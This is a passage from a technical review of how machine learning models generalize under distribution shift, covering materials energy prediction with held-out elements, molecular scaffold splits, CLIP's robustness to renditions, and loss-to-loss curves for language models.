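No training material contains the missing element, so every missing-element task counts as extrapolation under strict support, which therefore can't separate the easy tasks from the hard ones. Coverage on a two-dimensional map of the features separates them much better.

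| Left out of training | Database | Test materials covered | Quality of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | JARVIS | 76% | R² much lower for the uncovered 24% |
| Oxygen | JARVIS | 13% | R² above 0.9 for some covered materials, near 0 for uncovered ones |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | 13% | R² of 0.8 for covered materials |
| Elements of the fifth period | Materials Project | 93% | R² of at least 0.95 for ALIGNN |
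| Structures with five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% | Error lower than in distribution |

The last row bears on a claim in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), which describes good predictions for materials with more than four elements as an "emergent" ability of large models. Li and colleagues reply that nearly all such materials lie in regions that the training data cover, so the test measures interpolation. They also found that error fell steadily as the training set grew, with no sudden improvement.

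A material containing an element absent from training can still resemble the training data, because most of the models describe elements by attributes such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table. Magnesium, for example, has near neighbours by these measures even if no training material contains it. In a dataset of about 1,200 structures made from six neighbouring metals, chromium to copper, XGBoost achieved an R² of 0.87 to 0.93 on materials containing a metal left out of training, compared with 0.93 in distribution. LLM-Prop receives each element as a text symbol, with no built-in information about which elements are similar. It did well in distribution but was the worst model in most missing-element tasks.

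### Learning curves as trend lines

Li and colleagues tested the effect of more data by training ALIGNN on random samples of increasing size. They measured its error on ordinary held-out materials and on the group they had removed from training. Each sample size gives one point on a plot of shifted error against in-distribution error, so a learning curve can also serve as a trend line.

In-distribution error fell steadily as the training set grew, but the shifted error depended on the task:

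- For structures with five or more elements, it fell as well.
- For fluorine compounds in the Materials Project, it was already high with 100 training examples and got worse up to 100,000.
- For hydrogen compounds in the Materials Project, it first fell and then rose.
- For hydrogen compounds in OQMD, it rose fivefold between 10⁴ and 10⁶ training examples.

On some other poorly covered tasks, more data helped marginally. In the journal version (*Communications Materials*, 2025), Li and colleagues call the effects on such tasks "limited or adverse".

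The next table shows these patterns as slopes. The energies are invented, and only the fivefold rise comes from the study. In each row, in-distribution error falls from 0.08 to 0.02 eV per atom as the training set grows. Both axes show error, so a rising line means that shifted error falls as in-distribution error falls.

| Pattern | Shifted error, small training set | Shifted error, large training set | Slope | Slope on logarithmic axes |
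|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, steady improvement | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Uncovered, marginal improvement | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Uncovered, fivefold rise | 0.20 | 1.00 | −13 | −1.2 |

The middle row looks flat only on logarithmic axes, which compare proportional changes. In-distribution error falls by 75% and shifted error by 4%, but shifted error starts so much higher that its absolute decrease is a third as large as the in-distribution decrease.

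The first two rows match what the hypothesis predicts. The task also stays the same while coverage varies, which is true of few other experiments. But the hydrogen and fluorine results don't fit Premise 3, because the models got worse on the missing group instead of merely failing to improve. Because the learning curve for hydrogen in the Materials Project is V-shaped, the trend rises among models with little training data and falls among those with more.

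ALIGNN seems to have done worse on hydrogen compounds in OQMD with more training data because it increasingly overestimated their energies. After training on 1% of the hydrogen-free materials, its errors were centred near zero, but with more data they spread out and shifted upwards. Longer training could also increase the error on held-out elements. When XGBoost trained without fluorine, its error on fluorine compounds fell for about 20 rounds and then kept rising, while its in-distribution error continued to fall.

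Such a bias can leave much of the ranking intact. ALIGNN's predictions on the Materials Project correlated at about 0.9 with the true energies of oxygen compounds and 0.7 with those of hydrogen compounds, although R² was poor for both. The best linear correction would raise R² to the square of the correlation, or about 0.8 and 0.5. A chemist who only wants to rank candidate materials might therefore see a different trend from one who needs accurate energies.

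### When better models keep their lead

Comparing the five model types gives a second kind of trend line, closer to the one used for image classifiers. On the Materials Project, in-distribution errors were 0.033 eV per atom for ALIGNN, 0.052 for GMP, 0.063 for LLM-Prop, 0.078 for XGBoost and 0.090 for random forest.

For missing crystal symmetries, the ranking closely followed this order. For missing elements, it depended on how hard the task was. ALIGNN was far ahead on easy elements such as iron and bismuth, and GMP did best on moderately hard ones such as phosphorus and lithium. Random forest, which had the highest in-distribution error, came first or second on the hardest elements, hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Overall, though, models with lower in-distribution error passed a given R² threshold on more of the missing-element tasks.

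Like the learning curves, these rankings show that better models lose their advantage on the least covered elements. With only five models, though, a reversed ranking could as easily come from scatter as from a line that slopes downward.

### Coverage or a changed relation

The coverage estimates depend on the two-dimensional map and the chosen density threshold. More seriously, the map for ALIGNN uses the trained model's own features. If the model never learned how oxygen resembles other elements, the low coverage of oxygen compounds could partly result from the failure it is meant to explain.

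The uncovered tasks are also few and chemically unusual. To find the source of the errors, Li and colleagues trained a second XGBoost model to correct the first and measured how much each feature contributed to the corrections. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, chemical composition contributed much more than crystal structure. They conclude that the relation between chemistry and energy differs drastically for these elements, so what the models learn from other elements doesn't transfer.

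This would explain why more data can do harm. A model that learns the usual relation more precisely also applies it more confidently where it fails, much as an image classifier can rely on a background that has become misleading. The shift is still a covariate shift if the input is the complete crystal, because the same physics determines all the energies. But two crystals with similar descriptors may have different energies if only one contains hydrogen. The experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from low coverage and how much from this difference in energies.

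*Transfer Learning from Homogeneous to Heterogeneous* (2026) fine-tunes a pretrained model on molybdenum alloys and tests it on an added element. Partial exposure to that element lowered the average energy error from 77 to 20 meV per atom, which is a difference in error level, not in slope.

*Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) studies extrapolation in the output by training on materials with formation energies between −1.7 and 0.1 eV per atom and testing on materials outside that range. The predictions had an R² of 0.975 and a typical error of 0.205 eV per atom. Materials with energies outside the training range don't necessarily have unfamiliar structures, so the training data may have covered the test materials well.

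The high R² also depends on how widely the test energies vary. The R² and the error together imply that these energies have a standard deviation of about 1.3 eV per atom. If the standard deviation were 0.5 eV per atom, the same errors would give an R² of only 0.83.

### Held-out positions, sizes and colours

Images with known factors allow a cleaner comparison between values missing from within the training range and values beyond it. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models to predict factors such as an object's position, size and colour from an image. The images were simple two-dimensional shapes (dSprites), rendered rooms (Shapes3D), photographs of objects on a robotic finger (MPI3D) and generated faces (CelebGlow).

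The experiments split each dataset in several ways. In MPI3D, for example, the horizontal position runs from 0 to 39. The interpolation test holds out positions 5, 15, 24 and 34, while the extrapolation test holds out 36 to 39. A composition test holds out combinations of values that each appear in training, and a random split serves as the in-distribution baseline.

Extrapolation scores were far below the baseline on all four datasets. Interpolation scores fell only slightly for the faces and stayed fairly high for the rendered rooms, but they dropped sharply for the robot photographs (MPI3D) and the simple shapes. Being inside the training range was therefore not enough for good predictions, even though the held-out positions in MPI3D were only one step from a training position.

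The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of being outside the training range from the effect of distance from the training data. In MPI3D, the extrapolated positions are one to four steps from the nearest training position. A fairer test would compare position 36 with position 5, because each is one step from a training position.

When the models extrapolated, they made similar mistakes. Their predictions for the held-out factor correlated with one another at 0.57 or higher, except on the faces. Most predictions were too close to the factor's average in the training data. This resembles the regression model with unseen directions, where every model makes the same uninformative prediction and the line is flat.

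But a pull towards the average doesn't by itself make the line flat. For positions 36 to 39 in MPI3D, a model that always predicts the training average of 17.5 has an R² of about −2.0. One that predicts halfway between the average and the true position scores 0.25, and one that always predicts 35, the largest training value, scores 0.94. Their scores differ greatly, even though all three predict values too close to the average. The line would be flat only if better models were pulled as strongly as weaker ones. Schott and colleagues report drops in scores, not a slope across models.

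The paper's plots could also create an artificial floor because they show every negative R² as 0, so models that score −2.0 and −0.5 look equally bad. Fitting a trend line to the original values, which are in the paper's appendix, would avoid this problem.

Schott and colleagues also trained a small network that only had to copy the true factors, which it received as input. It extrapolated almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.997. The held-out values were the same as before, so the difficulty was in recovering the factor from the image. As with the chemical elements, the choice of features largely determines whether a model can extrapolate.

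### Molecules and their scaffolds

Drug researchers often test models on molecules with new scaffolds. A scaffold is the rings and connecting links that remain when a molecule's side chains are removed. Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, compared splitting data by scaffold with nine other splits, using 14 models and eight datasets. Some of the other splits cluster molecules by chemical similarity and hold out whole clusters. One split, called Lo-Hi, removes molecules until no test molecule has a similarity above 0.4 to any training molecule.

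The distance measure compares each test molecule with its five nearest training molecules. The median distance was 0.58 for random splits, 0.61 for scaffold splits and 0.71 for Lo-Hi. Scaffold splits are nearly as easy as random ones because the datasets average only about two molecules per scaffold, so similar molecules often end up on both sides of the split. Kinds of split with larger distances tended to have larger performance drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.9.

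The performance measure is ROC-AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen active molecule a higher score than a randomly chosen inactive one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The next table shows the correlation between in-distribution and shifted ROC-AUC for decision trees and other classical methods, for graph networks, and for pretrained graph networks. The last column gives a least-squares slope, fitted for this report to the average scores of the eight datasets.

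| Split | Correlation, classical | Correlation, graph networks | Correlation, pretrained | Slope through dataset averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Scaffold | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| Simplified scaffold | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.9 |
| K-means clusters | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| Lo-Hi | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.2 |

The lower correlations and slopes on the harder splits are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than they appear, because the hypothesis is about whether better models keep their advantage on the same task. The correlations pool all eight datasets, whose average in-distribution scores range from about 0.67 to 0.88, so they largely reflect whether an easy dataset stays easy after the shift. The fitted slopes reflect only that.

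Fooladi and colleagues' averages for each family of models allow a rough check. The table compares classical methods with pretrained graph networks on two datasets. On hERG, models predict whether a compound blocks a heart ion channel, and on HIV, they predict antiviral activity. The UMAP split clusters the molecules on a two-dimensional map.

| Dataset and split | Classical, in distribution → shifted | Pretrained, in distribution → shifted | Slope between them |
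|---|---|---|---|
| hERG, scaffold | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.86 → 0.82 | 1.0 |
| hERG, UMAP clusters | 0.91 → 0.66 | 0.87 → 0.70 | −1.0 |
| hERG, Lo-Hi | 0.90 → 0.64 | 0.87 → 0.66 | −0.7 |
| HIV, scaffold | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 1.0 |
| HIV, UMAP clusters | 0.82 → 0.64 | 0.78 → 0.58 | 1.5 |
| HIV, Lo-Hi | 0.81 → 0.66 | 0.76 → 0.48 | 3.6 |

For scaffold splits, the slope is 1 on both datasets. On the harder splits, it becomes negative for hERG and steeper for HIV, although performance falls by a broadly similar amount. Each slope is calculated from two averages whose in-distribution values differ by only a few points, so the exact slopes mean little. But distance alone can't easily explain their opposite signs.

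Correlations within single datasets also vary. When Fooladi and colleagues held out the most dissimilar clusters, the correlation was positive for a mutation dataset, near zero for a liver enzyme dataset and negative for a dataset on another liver enzyme. They warn that in-distribution scores within a dataset spanned a narrow range, averaging 0.06 for classical methods and 0.16 for pretrained networks, which can by itself flatten a fitted line.

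### Similarity within one test set

Researchers can also keep the training set and the models fixed and sort the test molecules by similarity to the training data. *Rethinking the Generalization of Drug Target Affinity Prediction Algorithms* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. Random splits contain few unfamiliar molecules. For the protein EGFR, only 16 of 873 test molecules had a similarity below one third. On those 16, the best model, SAM-DTA, had a mean absolute error of 1.30, compared with 0.60 on the full test set.

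They then designed splits with roughly equal numbers of test molecules at low, medium and high similarity. The table gives the mean absolute errors of SAM-DTA and another network, PharmHGT, for three proteins.

| Protein | PharmHGT, similar molecules | SAM-DTA, similar molecules | PharmHGT, dissimilar molecules | SAM-DTA, dissimilar molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE1 | 0.475 | 0.481 | 1.140 | 1.031 |
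| Carbonic anhydrase I | 0.604 | 0.574 | 0.841 | 0.873 |
| Carbonic anhydrase II | 0.617 | 0.581 | 1.045 | 1.056 |

For each protein, the network with the lower error on similar molecules has the higher error on dissimilar ones. This is consistent with the hypothesis that a larger shift flattens the line, but most of the differences are small, and two networks are too few to distinguish a flat line from scatter.

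Other recent results mainly concern how much performance drops. *BOOM* (Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 150 combinations of models and molecular tasks, and even the best model's error on shifted data was on average three times its in-distribution error. As in the regression examples, the line can be steep despite such a gap.

*Assessing the Generalizability of Machine Learning and Physics-Based Methods with DNA-Encoded Libraries* (2026) reports that better in-distribution performance does not always mean better performance on molecules with new building blocks or a new core. Its examples compare results across different proteins, so they are more like the pooled molecular correlations than a trend line through models on one task.

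The measure of distance is also uncertain. *Benchmarking machine learning and molecular dynamics methods* (2026) notes that molecular fingerprints, which record the substructures in a molecule, may contain no useful information about fragments absent from training. Truly new compounds then all have a similarity near zero, however much they differ from one another. Numerical descriptors of the whole molecule change more gradually and are better suited to extrapolation, but a few highly variable descriptors can dominate the distance.

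## Changing the training data while the test set stays fixed

If support determines the slope, adding training data that cover the shifted test set should steepen the line even when the test sets stay the same. Suppose models trained only on photographs have a flat trend on a test set of drawings. Models trained on both photographs and drawings don't have to extrapolate to that test set, so their trend should be steep. Both groups are tested on the same images, so the difficulty of the images can't explain a change in the line.

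Broader datasets usually differ in other ways too. They are often far larger, and their labels may be of a different kind, such as web captions instead of class names. Size is less of a concern, because Miller and colleagues found that training on random subsets moves a model along its line, so more data of the same kind should not produce a new line. Measuring the effect of the labels requires a controlled comparison.

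Most of these studies also report effective robustness rather than the slope, and they measure it from the line for ImageNet-trained networks. The next table uses three invented lines on the probit scale to show why this matters.

| Training data | Shifted accuracy at 60% on ImageNet | At 70% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, slope 0.2 | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Broad, slope 0.2 | 43% | 45% | 48% |
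| Broad, slope 1 | 35% | 45% | 58% |

A model with 70% accuracy on ImageNet has the same effective robustness, about 26 points, on either of the broad lines. Only the last line matches the hypothesis's prediction.

### Pretraining on ImageNet

Miller and colleagues compared networks trained from scratch on a task with networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on it. Pretraining raised both in-distribution and shifted accuracy on all three tasks they plotted. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, the fine-tuned networks stayed on the same line as the networks trained from scratch. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the fine-tuned networks followed a different line. This line also fitted better, with an R² of 0.88 compared with 0.54 for the networks trained from scratch.

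They conjecture that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helps with unfamiliar camera angles, but not with satellite images, which are always taken from above. This fits the hypothesis reasonably well. CIFAR-10 probably covers CIFAR-10.2 already, so broader data would add little there. But the amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also affected the line for the wildlife photographs, even though it doesn't change which images the networks were trained on.

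In their Gaussian model, pretraining can raise the line without making it steeper. If the pretraining data contain information about Δ, the random part of the shift, the pretrained classifiers could lie above the line. With the values from their simulation, a cosine of only 0.03 between the weights and Δ would raise the shifted accuracy of a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy from 82% to about 91%. If all the pretrained classifiers have the same cosine with Δ, the slope stays at α/γ.

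Miller and colleagues also tested zero-shot prediction, in which models are used without any fine-tuning. The CIFAR-10 classes correspond to a subset of the ImageNet classes, so the researchers gave ImageNet networks enlarged CIFAR-10 images and allowed only the relevant answers. The results for these networks formed a separate line, closer to the line of equal accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 but still below it. Two CLIP models fell between this separate line and the old one, slightly above the old one.

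Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from fitting CIFAR-10 in particular. The rest seems to come from the new images being harder for current networks, although people do about equally well on both test sets.

These comparisons make "in-distribution" ambiguous. Miller and colleagues still call the CIFAR-10 test set in-distribution for a fine-tuned network, although CIFAR-10 is only part of the network's training data. For a zero-shot network, strictly speaking, neither axis shows in-distribution accuracy, so the line relates accuracy on two shifted test sets. A slope near 1 might then mean only that both sets are about equally far from the training data. Broader training data can therefore change the line by changing what the horizontal axis measures.

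### What makes CLIP robust

The same ambiguity affects CLIP, whose training makes the features of an image more similar to those of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a fox". Typical ImageNet networks lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6.

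Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution, the captions, the texts used at test time, and the contrastive loss that compares images with captions. They ruled out size because of the earlier results on random subsets.

One experiment isolated the effect of captions by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. One group of models trained on the images with these captions, and another trained on the same images with class labels. Both groups followed roughly the same lines, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP.

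Fang and colleagues next removed most of the language from a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. The dataset has no CIFAR-style class labels, but CLIP is robust when trained on it. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% across the shifted test sets. CLIP, trained on all the captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness. Changing the test-time texts or using other contrastive losses on ImageNet made little difference.

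They conclude that the training distribution is almost the only cause. But the evidence against captions as a cause comes from weak models. The best version of the caption experiment reached 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) also points out that the experiments covered only low accuracies. And "the training distribution" could mean several things, including variety in general or just the presence of drawings.

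### Removing close matches

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP does well because its training data contain images very similar to the test images. LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. For the ordinary ImageNet test images, the figures are 0.14% for LAION and 2.67% for ImageNet's training set. By this count, LAION is closer to ImageNet-Sketch than to the ordinary ImageNet test set, which is used to measure accuracy on the horizontal axis.

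They measured similarity by the cosine between features from a CLIP model. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then removed every image in a deduplicated LAION that was more similar to the test image than that one. This left LAION with no images closer to the test set than ImageNet's. They trained new CLIP models on the remaining LAION images and ImageNet's training images. ImageNet-R, in the table, contains art and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

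| Close matches removed | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| To ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| To ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| To six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

For a model with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the line for ImageNet-trained networks predicts about 14% on sketches. CLIP still scored 44.8% without the close matches in its training data, so removing them reduced its lead of about 36 points by only 5.4. Few images were removed compared with the 200 million that remained, so a general loss of training data is unlikely to explain the drop.

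Similarity still mattered for individual images. The original CLIP model classified about 35% of sketches correctly when the nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the training data contained a duplicate.

### Removing every drawing

The pruned data still contained many drawings. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the method removed similar sketches of dogs but could leave sketches of cats. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) later estimated that at least 6.4% of the images left after pruning for all six test sets, or more than ten million images, were renditions, such as drawings and paintings.

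For the 2024 study, researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based mainly on whether fine texture was preserved. They trained classifiers on part of this set and used strict thresholds to extract 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. They then trained CLIP on four versions of the data, each with 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets for three of these versions.

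| Training data | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

This is a much cleaner test than comparing CLIP with an ImageNet network, because dataset size, label type and model design stay the same and only the share of renditions changes substantially. Without renditions in training, accuracy on them falls by more than half, while accuracy on natural images hardly changes.

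Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe the difference as a loss of effective robustness, but they also repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, down to 4 million images, and those results are relevant to the slope. At every size, the models trained on natural images did about as well as the random-LAION models on natural test sets, but about 40% as well on most rendition test sets.

A constant ratio near 0.4 implies a flatter line when accuracy is measured in percentages. As an illustration, if rendition accuracy rises from 10% to 40% for the random-LAION models as the training set grows, it rises from 4% to 16% for the others over the same range of natural accuracy, so the others' slope is 0.4 times as large. On the probit scale, the rises are 1.03 and 0.76, so the others' slope is only about a quarter smaller. Other values in this range give a similar result.

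Removing a whole kind of image therefore seems to lower the line a good deal and flatten it somewhat. Premise 3 requires a flat line, and this one still slopes. Training on more natural images still improved accuracy on renditions, and models that started with more natural images needed far fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. A defender of the hypothesis could point out that the separation was imperfect. The classifier's precision was 98% on validation images, so about a million of the 57 million "natural" images may belong to the other categories.

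### Two ideas of coverage

The two results are compatible because the experiments removed different training images. The 2023 experiment removed images that were very similar to a test image, and CLIP kept most of its advantage on sketches. The 2024 experiment removed images that shared the test images' style, on the assumption that training on a sketch of a cat helps a model recognize a sketch of a dog. CLIP then lost much of its advantage.

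Mayilvahanan and colleagues had raised this possibility in the 2023 paper, asking whether CLIP can combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognize a sketch of a dog. If it can, the relevant support is closer to a set of known factors, such as style and object, than to a neighbourhood around each training image. Many successful predictions would then count as extrapolation under a nearest-neighbour distance. The domain standard requires someone to decide where a domain ends, and the same paper mentions tattoos and small sketches on photographed objects as unclear cases.

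Broad training data also fail to cover some ordinary changes. In the study that introduced NoisyMNIST, Li and colleagues adapted CLIP to handwritten digits by training only a linear classifier on its frozen features. On clean digits, the adapted model did about as well as a network of the same design trained from scratch. At the mildest of the ten noise levels, the gap between the two ResNet-50 versions grew by more than 40 percentage points in favour of the one trained from scratch.

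They suggest that heavy pixel noise is rare in CLIP's training data. With rotation, which is probably more common, the pretrained models were instead slightly worse at small and moderate angles and much better at large ones. But in a task with 15 bird species, networks pretrained on ImageNet performed better than CLIP under both added noise and reduced resolution, and the gap grew as the shift got stronger. The pretraining data's relation to the new task seemed to matter, as well as its range of styles.

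This comparison changes more than the training data, because the network trained from scratch could adapt all of its features to digits, while the pretrained models' features were frozen. Models with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy also had very different accuracies under mild noise, which shows scatter rather than flattening. Adding the mildest noise to the linear classifier's training data sometimes greatly improved the pretrained models, so their frozen features still contained useful information about noisy digits.

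### Lines between losses

For language models, researchers can compare many training sets without relying on accuracy. They use the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text. Lower is better. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six datasets, ranging from ordinary web text to pure computer code, and related each model's loss on its training distribution to its loss elsewhere. The relation was close to

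test loss = K · (training loss − E₀)^κ + E₁.

E₀ and E₁ are the estimated losses on the two datasets for a model with unlimited size and unlimited data from the training distribution. K and κ are fitted constants. The slope of this curve is K · κ · (training loss − E₀)^(κ−1), so as models improve, the curve flattens if κ is above 1, steepens if κ is below 1, and keeps a constant slope if κ is 1.

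The next table lists slopes calculated from their fits for models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages (E₀ = 1.97). For the question sets, the loss is measured on the correct answer.

| Test questions | κ | K | Slope at training loss 3.0 | Slope at training loss 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MMLU, science subjects | 0.53 | 2.35 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
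| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.36 | 4.68 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The closest analogue of flattening appeared in models trained on text with little or no code and tested on code. Their κ was clearly above 1, so further progress on English brought less and less improvement on code. With a κ of 2, for instance, halving the distance to E₀ also halves the slope. The result agrees with the hypothesis, since the training data barely cover code.

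Most of the question sets showed the opposite pattern. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that these tasks may lie in a rare part of the training data that models fit only when they are larger or have trained longer. If so, sparse coverage in the training data makes the curve steeper over the range they studied, as it did in the regression example with sparsely covered directions.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 model snapshots saved during training to test what moves these curves. They varied the training data, the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces), the model's design and size, the length of text it can process, and the optimizer settings. Changing the data moved the curve substantially. The tokenizer and the design had small effects, and the other changes had almost none.

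They also compared two very different designs, Llama and Mamba, at about 420 million parameters and about 8 billion training tokens. In the table, the validation losses are averaged over five text collections and the question losses over five sets of questions.

| Training data | Validation loss, Llama | Validation loss, Mamba | Question loss, Llama | Question loss, Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 3.63 | 4.04 | 3.88 |
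| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 3.41 | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| C4 (web text) | 3.58 | 3.61 | 4.78 | 4.75 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same validation loss, but their question losses differ by 0.74. More than four fifths of that difference comes from MMLU, a set of exam questions, where the losses are 2.24 and 5.33 respectively. The C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag and on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. Educational pages probably cover exam questions better than general web text does, so relevance to the test seems to matter more here than breadth.

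Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not measure coverage, and they describe whole curves moving rather than slopes changing. Their plots also use FineWeb-Edu loss as the horizontal axis for every model, including those trained on other data, so it is again unclear what "in-distribution" means.

Factors other than the data also matter. In the same study, some published models did not fit the expected curves, possibly because they used the same weights to read and to predict tokens. *Nexus* (2026) reports that a modified optimizer produced nearly the same pretraining loss but better results on later tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay during pretraining, and in some groups a model with a lower pretraining loss did worse on later tasks. These findings weaken the claim that equal loss on the same data implies equal performance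 elsewhere, although they don't show how large the exceptions can be.

Similar training curves are also weak evidence that two models have learned the same things. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the difference in loss between successive batches was about 50 times larger than the effect of one training step on loss. Models that receive the same batches in the same order will therefore have loss curves of similar shape, whatever the optimizer. Measuring loss on fixed validation texts, as in the 2025 study, avoids this effect.

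### Why a slope in loss is not a slope in accuracy

Loss depends on the probability of the correct answer, while accuracy depends on whether that answer is more probable than the alternatives. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.05 and a wrong one 0.08. If training doubles both, the loss falls by 0.69, but the model still chooses the wrong answer. If training doubles only the correct answer's probability, the loss falls by the same amount and the model gets the question right.

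Brandfonbrener and colleagues had trouble predicting accuracy from training loss for this reason, and because accuracy levels off at chance for weak models while a power law does not. They found it easier to relate accuracy to loss on the test questions. When they plotted the two against each other, models from all six training sets fell roughly on one curve. Changing the training data seems to affect accuracy mainly through test loss, but the curve is nearly flat where accuracy is near chance.

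Small differences in loss may not show up in accuracy. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared two versions of a 130-million-parameter model whose validation losses differed by 0.017. Their average accuracies on seven tasks were 41.7% and 42.0%, and models of this size score close to chance on several of those tasks. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) also reports settings in which pretraining loss did not predict results on chemical tasks, although larger models and more data steadily lowered that loss.

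On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the slopes for accuracy and loss can differ greatly. The Mamba models in *LLMs on the Line* never scored above chance on it, so a plot of their accuracy would be flat, but their loss on the correct answers still fell along the same kind of curve as on the easier tasks.
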